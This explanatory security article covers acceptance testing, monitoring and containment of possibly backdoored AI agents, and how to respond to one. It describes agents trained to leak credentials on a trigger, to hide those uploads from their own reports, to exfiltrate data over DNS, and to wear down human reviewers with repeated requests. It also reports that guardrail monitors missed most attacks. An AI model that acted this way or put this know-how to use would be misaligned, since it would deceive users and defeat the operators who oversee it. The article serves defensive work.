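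## Testing the finished agent and limiting what it can do

The usual test before deploying an agent counts how many tasks it completes, which reveals very little about backdoors. Guardrail models that monitor a running agent missed most attacks in the main published test. Limits on the agent's tools, data and connections are more dependable because they can block a harmful action even when nobody knows the trigger. However, they can't fully prevent an agent from misusing the access it needs for its job.

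### Why a compromised agent passes acceptance tests

Training an agent on poisoned traces can improve its performance nearly as much as training it on clean ones. In the environment-poisoning experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, task success rose from 22.6% to 43.8% on τ-bench and from 0.6% to 16.3% on WebArena. A developer who compared each agent with the model it started from would probably approve it.

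The poison did not cause the improvement. In the direct-poisoning experiments, training on clean retail traces raised the same model's *τ-bench* score to 41.7%, while adding poison to the traces produced scores between 35.4% and 39.1%. A smaller model showed a similar gap. But a developer could notice the gap only by training a clean model for comparison, and anyone who had the clean traces would deploy that model instead.

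Other kinds of backdoor are just as hard to see in test scores. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built agents that upload the user's credentials once the date reaches a chosen year. On 18 benchmarks, the backdoored versions of an eight-billion-parameter model averaged within 0.6 percentage points of the original. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the largest agents poisoned during pretraining started their commands correctly in 67.2% of clean tests, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned agent.

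An attack is easier to notice when it interrupts the user's task. Boisvert and colleagues trained a web agent to visit an attacker's website. In tests where the attack succeeded 69% of the time, the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, so anyone measuring performance in those tests would have seen that something was wrong.

But those tests contained the trigger. If every redirected run failed, all the completed tasks came from the other 31% of runs, where the success rate was

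$$\frac{5}{31} \approx 16\%$$

This is about the normal rate for these web agents, so the agent would probably have passed an acceptance test on clean pages. It would start failing after deployment, when it reached a page with the trigger. An operator who tracks task success for each website could spot the drop.

### Checking actions as well as results

A better acceptance test also scores the actions the agent takes while completing a task. The tester lists the tools, recipients and data that each task requires, then examines every action outside the list. An agent that sent a customer's address to an unknown server would fail this test even if it processed the customer's return correctly.

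The tester should use the software's log to see what the agent did, because the agent's own account may leave out some actions. At the standard setting, none of the triggered replies in *SilentCall* mentioned the upload. The original model, when shown the same upload in its history, mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The backdoored agents had learned to omit the upload because the replies they were trained on never mentioned it.

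Tests should also vary the date, the available tools and the agent's instructions. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) built a model that leaks a secret only when it has a command-line tool, so someone testing it as an ordinary chatbot would not see the leak.

Raising a model's temperature, which makes it choose less likely words more often, can also expose a backdoor. Without the trigger, the *SilentCall* agents produced the malicious call in at most 0.6% of tests at the standard temperature, but in 2.1% to 4.1% at a very high one. A clean model never produced it in 12,000 tests. At a rate of 2%, about 150 tests give a 95% chance of seeing the call at least once. The researchers knew which call to look for, but an auditor would have to recognise it among the ordinary mistakes that models make at high temperatures. As with other tests that lack the trigger, finding no malicious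 call is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

### Guardrail models on a running agent

Boisvert and colleagues tested two guardrail models on their environment-poisoned agents. LlamaFirewall checked for injected instructions, insecure code and hidden characters, while Granite Guardian checked for jailbreaks and unethical or harmful behaviour. Each monitored the agent's observations and actions, and ended the task if it flagged anything.

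| | Attack success, *τ-bench* | Attack success, WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 100% | 91.7% |
| LlamaFirewall | 100% | 84.6% |
| Granite Guardian | 100% | 92.7% |

The one-point rise with Granite Guardian is within random variation. These tests should have suited an injection filter, because the agent's input contained the attacker's instructions and not just a harmless-looking trigger.

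LlamaFirewall did better in one of the direct-poisoning tests, where it cut attack success on unfamiliar airline tasks from 54.6% to 36.8% for a three-billion-parameter agent. For a seven-billion-parameter agent in the same test, attack success was 98.1% without LlamaFirewall and 99.1% with it.

A monitor designed for tool calls was more successful. In *SilentCall*, a small classifier checked each shell command, and a language model then read the conversation to decide whether the user's request justified the most suspicious ones. On 10,007 commands, this caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. If those errors are independent, a session of 40 legitimate commands has about a 50% chance of at least one false alarm:

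$$1 - (1 - 0.0173)^{40} \approx 50\%$$

All the malicious calls used the same command, so the perfect detection rate may not apply to other attacks. Uploading credentials is also suspicious in itself, unlike handling addresses, which a customer-service agent does routinely.

### Limits that don't depend on finding the trigger

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted and have the surrounding software decide which actions to allow. This approach does not depend on why the model attempts a prohibited action, and the paper explicitly leaves open the possibility that the weights contain a backdoor.

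| Limit | What it can stop | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: only the tools and records the task needs | Reading other customers' records; deleting files | Misuse of the remaining tools | Unusual requests need staff help |
| Approved destinations | Sending data to an unfamiliar server | Sending data through an approved email or storage service | Someone must approve each new site or partner |
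| Sandbox: an isolated computer for the agent | Damage to other files and programs | Harm through any account or connection inside the sandbox | Some downloads and tools stop working |
| Human confirmation | Rare, obviously harmful steps, such as a very large refund | Harmful steps that look routine | Delays and tired reviewers |
| Logs of outbound data | Repeated leaks, if someone reads the logs in time | The first leak | Staff time and more stored personal data |

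An allow-list of tools is weak if it ignores how the agent uses them. An approved email tool can send a customer list to anyone unless the software also checks the recipient and the content. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) collected 33 attack variants that worked on their simulated tools. Allowing or blocking whole tools would have let 27 of them through. Careful checks of recipients, file locations and other details would have let six through, and task-specific permissions only one.

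A sandbox can leak data through any connection it leaves open. The backdoor in *Model-as-a-Trojan* could still leak its secret when a firewall blocked everything except DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Limiting lookups to approved names stopped the leak, and the refused lookups appeared in a log. Haryati and Zychlinski emphasise that the log helps only if someone reads it or sets an alert.

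An approved service can also give an agent indirect access to the rest of the internet. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents were allowed to download software packages through a shared service that could also make other internet requests for them. A developer therefore needs to know what each approved service can do, as well as its address.

Haryati and Zychlinski also recommend keeping passwords and keys out of the agent's environment. The software can instead fetch a short-lived key when a tool needs one. They suggest planting decoy credentials, which nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any attempt to log in with one is strong evidence of a leak.

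Confirmation works best for a few important actions. Pallakonda and colleagues describe how users check every tool call at first, then switch to automatic approval as the agent keeps producing good results. The confirmation screen should show the actual recipient and data, taken from the proposed tool call rather than the agent's summary. Even a careful reviewer can fail if an agent keeps asking. Someone who misses 10% of harmful requests has a 65% chance of approving at least one in ten:

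$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

### How the limits perform with a compromised model

Aljumaily and colleagues compared several defences on 13 tasks and 12 tools. They simulated a compromised model that always obeys the attacker and tries every attack in their collection. They also tested real models against prompt injections but did not test one with a backdoor.

| Defence | Simulated compromised model: any unauthorised action | Simulated compromised model: severe action | Real seven-billion-parameter model: attacker's goal achieved |
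|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 100% | 100% | 55% |
| Tool allow-list | 92% | 62% | 67% |
| Careful checks of tool inputs | 62% | 8% | 22% |
| Permissions specific to the task | 23% | 0% | 8% |
| Human approval without other rules | 100% | 100% | Not tested |

Task-specific permissions performed best overall. If a user asks the agent to email a report to a manager, for example, the software could permit one email to that manager and nothing else. The real model completed 99% of its ordinary tasks under such permissions, the same as without them. The remaining attacks in the simulation used only permitted actions, such as putting false information in a report or a phishing link in an email the agent was allowed to send.

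The simulated attacker is harsher than most backdoors, which usually make an agent take one particular action. But the permissions in this test fitted the tasks unusually well. When each rule had an 80% chance of being present, the average harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62 on a ten-point scale. Similarly, *AGENTCAP* (2026), a system that restricts an agent to the authority granted for a task, cannot make up for a policy that grants too much.

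Writing a new policy by hand for every request is impractical, so developers may ask a language model to do it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that such a policy is not guaranteed to be correct. A backdoored agent that wrote its own permissions could allow the attacker's action. Using a separate model to write the policy would reduce this risk, but fixed rules written by people should still set the outer limits.

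Human approval failed in the simulation because the compromised model could keep asking until a reviewer made a mistake. Automatically refusing all requests after the first in each task cut the severe-action rate from 100% to 17%, but also lowered completion of ordinary tasks from 99.5% to 95.4%. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly reviewers tire, not on measurements of real reviewers.

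### Keeping web text away from decisions

Some agent designs keep text in web pages and emails from influencing important actions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one called FIDES. A planner model chooses the actions, and the software hides untrusted text from it behind a placeholder. A second model, which has no tools, can read the hidden text and return a restricted answer, such as a date. If the planner needs to read the text directly, the software marks the conversation as untrusted and restricts what the agent can do next.

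FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo, a suite of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) builds on FIDES with Prudentia, which gives the planner the security rules so it can try to avoid breaking them. Prudentia blocked every attack in a set of browser tests where attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. The browser tasks were simple, such as posting a comment, and did not require the planner to read untrusted text.

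Both papers assume that the planner model is trustworthy, so their results do not cover a backdoored planner. Their rules show where protection might remain. In the setup that Kolluri and colleagues describe, the software allows the agent to send data $d$ to recipients $R$ if

$$\text{the conversation is trusted} \quad \text{or} \quad R \subseteq \text{readers}(d)$$

where $\text{readers}(d)$ is the set of people allowed to read the data.

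These designs could help against a backdoor triggered by text on a web page, although neither paper tested this. If the software hides the page's text from the planner, the trigger never reaches it. If the planner does read the page, the software treats the conversation as untrusted and either blocks a transfer to an unauthorised recipient or asks a person to approve it.

If the trigger is in the user's request or the system date, the conversation remains trusted and the rule allows the leak. Requiring authorised recipients in every case would block the leak but also stop a user from deliberately sending a document to someone new. Customer records are a difficult case because the company's database may seem trustworthy even though customers typed some of its contents.

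The separation also makes agents less useful. Earlier designs reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. With one OpenAI model, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asks before every important action. Such rules can also block harmless actions. In an example from *Kairos* (2026), an agent that has read a paper online may be unable to add a summary of it to a local file, even though the user asked it to.

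### A customer-service agent that leaks records

Suppose a retailer's agent handles 2,000 conversations a day. It can look up any customer, change orders, send emails and make web requests. Its backdoor activates when it reads a phrase that a seller has put in a product description, which happens in 20 conversations a day. Each time, the agent collects 50 customer records and sends them to the attacker. The table shows how many records leak each day as the retailer adds one limit after another, assuming the backdoor always works.

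| Limits so far | Backdoor that uses a web request | Backdoor that uses email |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The agent can read only the current customer's record | 20 | 20 |
| Web requests can go only to approved services | 0 | 20 |
| Emails can go only to the address in that customer's record | 0 | 0, unless the agent can change that address |
| A change of address requires a code sent to the old address | 0 | 0 |

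Restricting the agent's access to records greatly reduces the damage, even if no leak is blocked. It also makes the agent less flexible, because it can no longer help with a gift by looking up the recipient's account. The limit on web requests stops an attack that uses the retailer's general web tool, but an attacker who expected this limit could have trained the agent to use email instead. The email rule prevents this, but it means staff must handle requests to send a receipt to an accountant.

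Running the agent in a sandbox would protect the retailer's other computers but would not stop these leaks, because the email system sends messages from outside the sandbox. Having staff confirm each email could replace the email rule, but it would be expensive and less reliable. If the agent sends one ordinary email per conversation, staff would have to read about 2,000 a day. If they missed 10% of the harmful ones, about two records would still leak each day.

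Logs would show the agent repeatedly trying to contact the same server or email address after reading one product description. The retailer should investigate even if every attempt fails, because the agent may also do harmful things that the rules allow, such as canceling the customer's order or emailing the customer a malicious link.

### Responding to a suspected backdoor

An operator who sees these attempts should first disconnect the agent from its tools and replace every password or key it could have used. The operator should also preserve the weights, instructions, memory, software settings and complete logs. They should save any web pages involved at once, because the attacker may change them, and prioritize the exact text the agent received over a later copy. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* stresses that unusual tool calls may reveal a backdoor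 only if someone logs and inspects them outside the agent's control.

The operator can then replay the saved input in an isolated system with fake data and tools that only record requests. Comparing several versions of the agent helps locate the source.

| What happens in the replay | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Unrelated models also attack, but only when the page contains the attacker's instructions | Prompt injection |
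| The agent attacks only with its saved memory or plug-ins | Memory or plug-ins |
| The agent attacks with a clean memory, but its base model does not | Fine-tuning data |
| The agent and its base model both attack | Base model |

Each comparison needs many tests in varied contexts because a weakened backdoor may activate only occasionally. The operator should compare how often each model follows injected instructions, since environment poisoning can make an agent follow them much more often than other models. Fine-tuning a copy of the base model on unrelated clean traces would help check for a backdoor that appears only after fine-tuning, as in some of the pretraining attacks.

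If the backdoor seems to come from the fine-tuning data, the operator can search the traces for the trigger and the attacker's address, then link the matches to a supplier or website. Other agents trained on the same data need the same investigation. The operator can then retrain the original base model on the cleaned traces. If the backdoor comes from the base model, the operator has to replace that model and every agent built from it.

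A backup is safe to restore only if it predates the compromise and contains no poisoned memory or settings. Before deployment, the new agent should pass tests with the old trigger and several variations of it. A filter that blocks the trigger can help in the meantime, but variations may still activate the backdoor.

Other users of the base model also need a warning. The operator should first compare the file's hash with that of the publisher's original, because someone may have added the backdoor to a repackaged copy. Pallakonda and colleagues single out compressed versions as a risk, since many people run them instead of the original. The operator should then send the hash and the evidence to the publisher, the repository that hosts the model and other known users. Publishing the trigger immediately would help everyone test their agents, but would also let anyone activate the backdoor in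 agents that are still running. It is safer to share the trigger privately first, so that operators have time to disconnect their agents.
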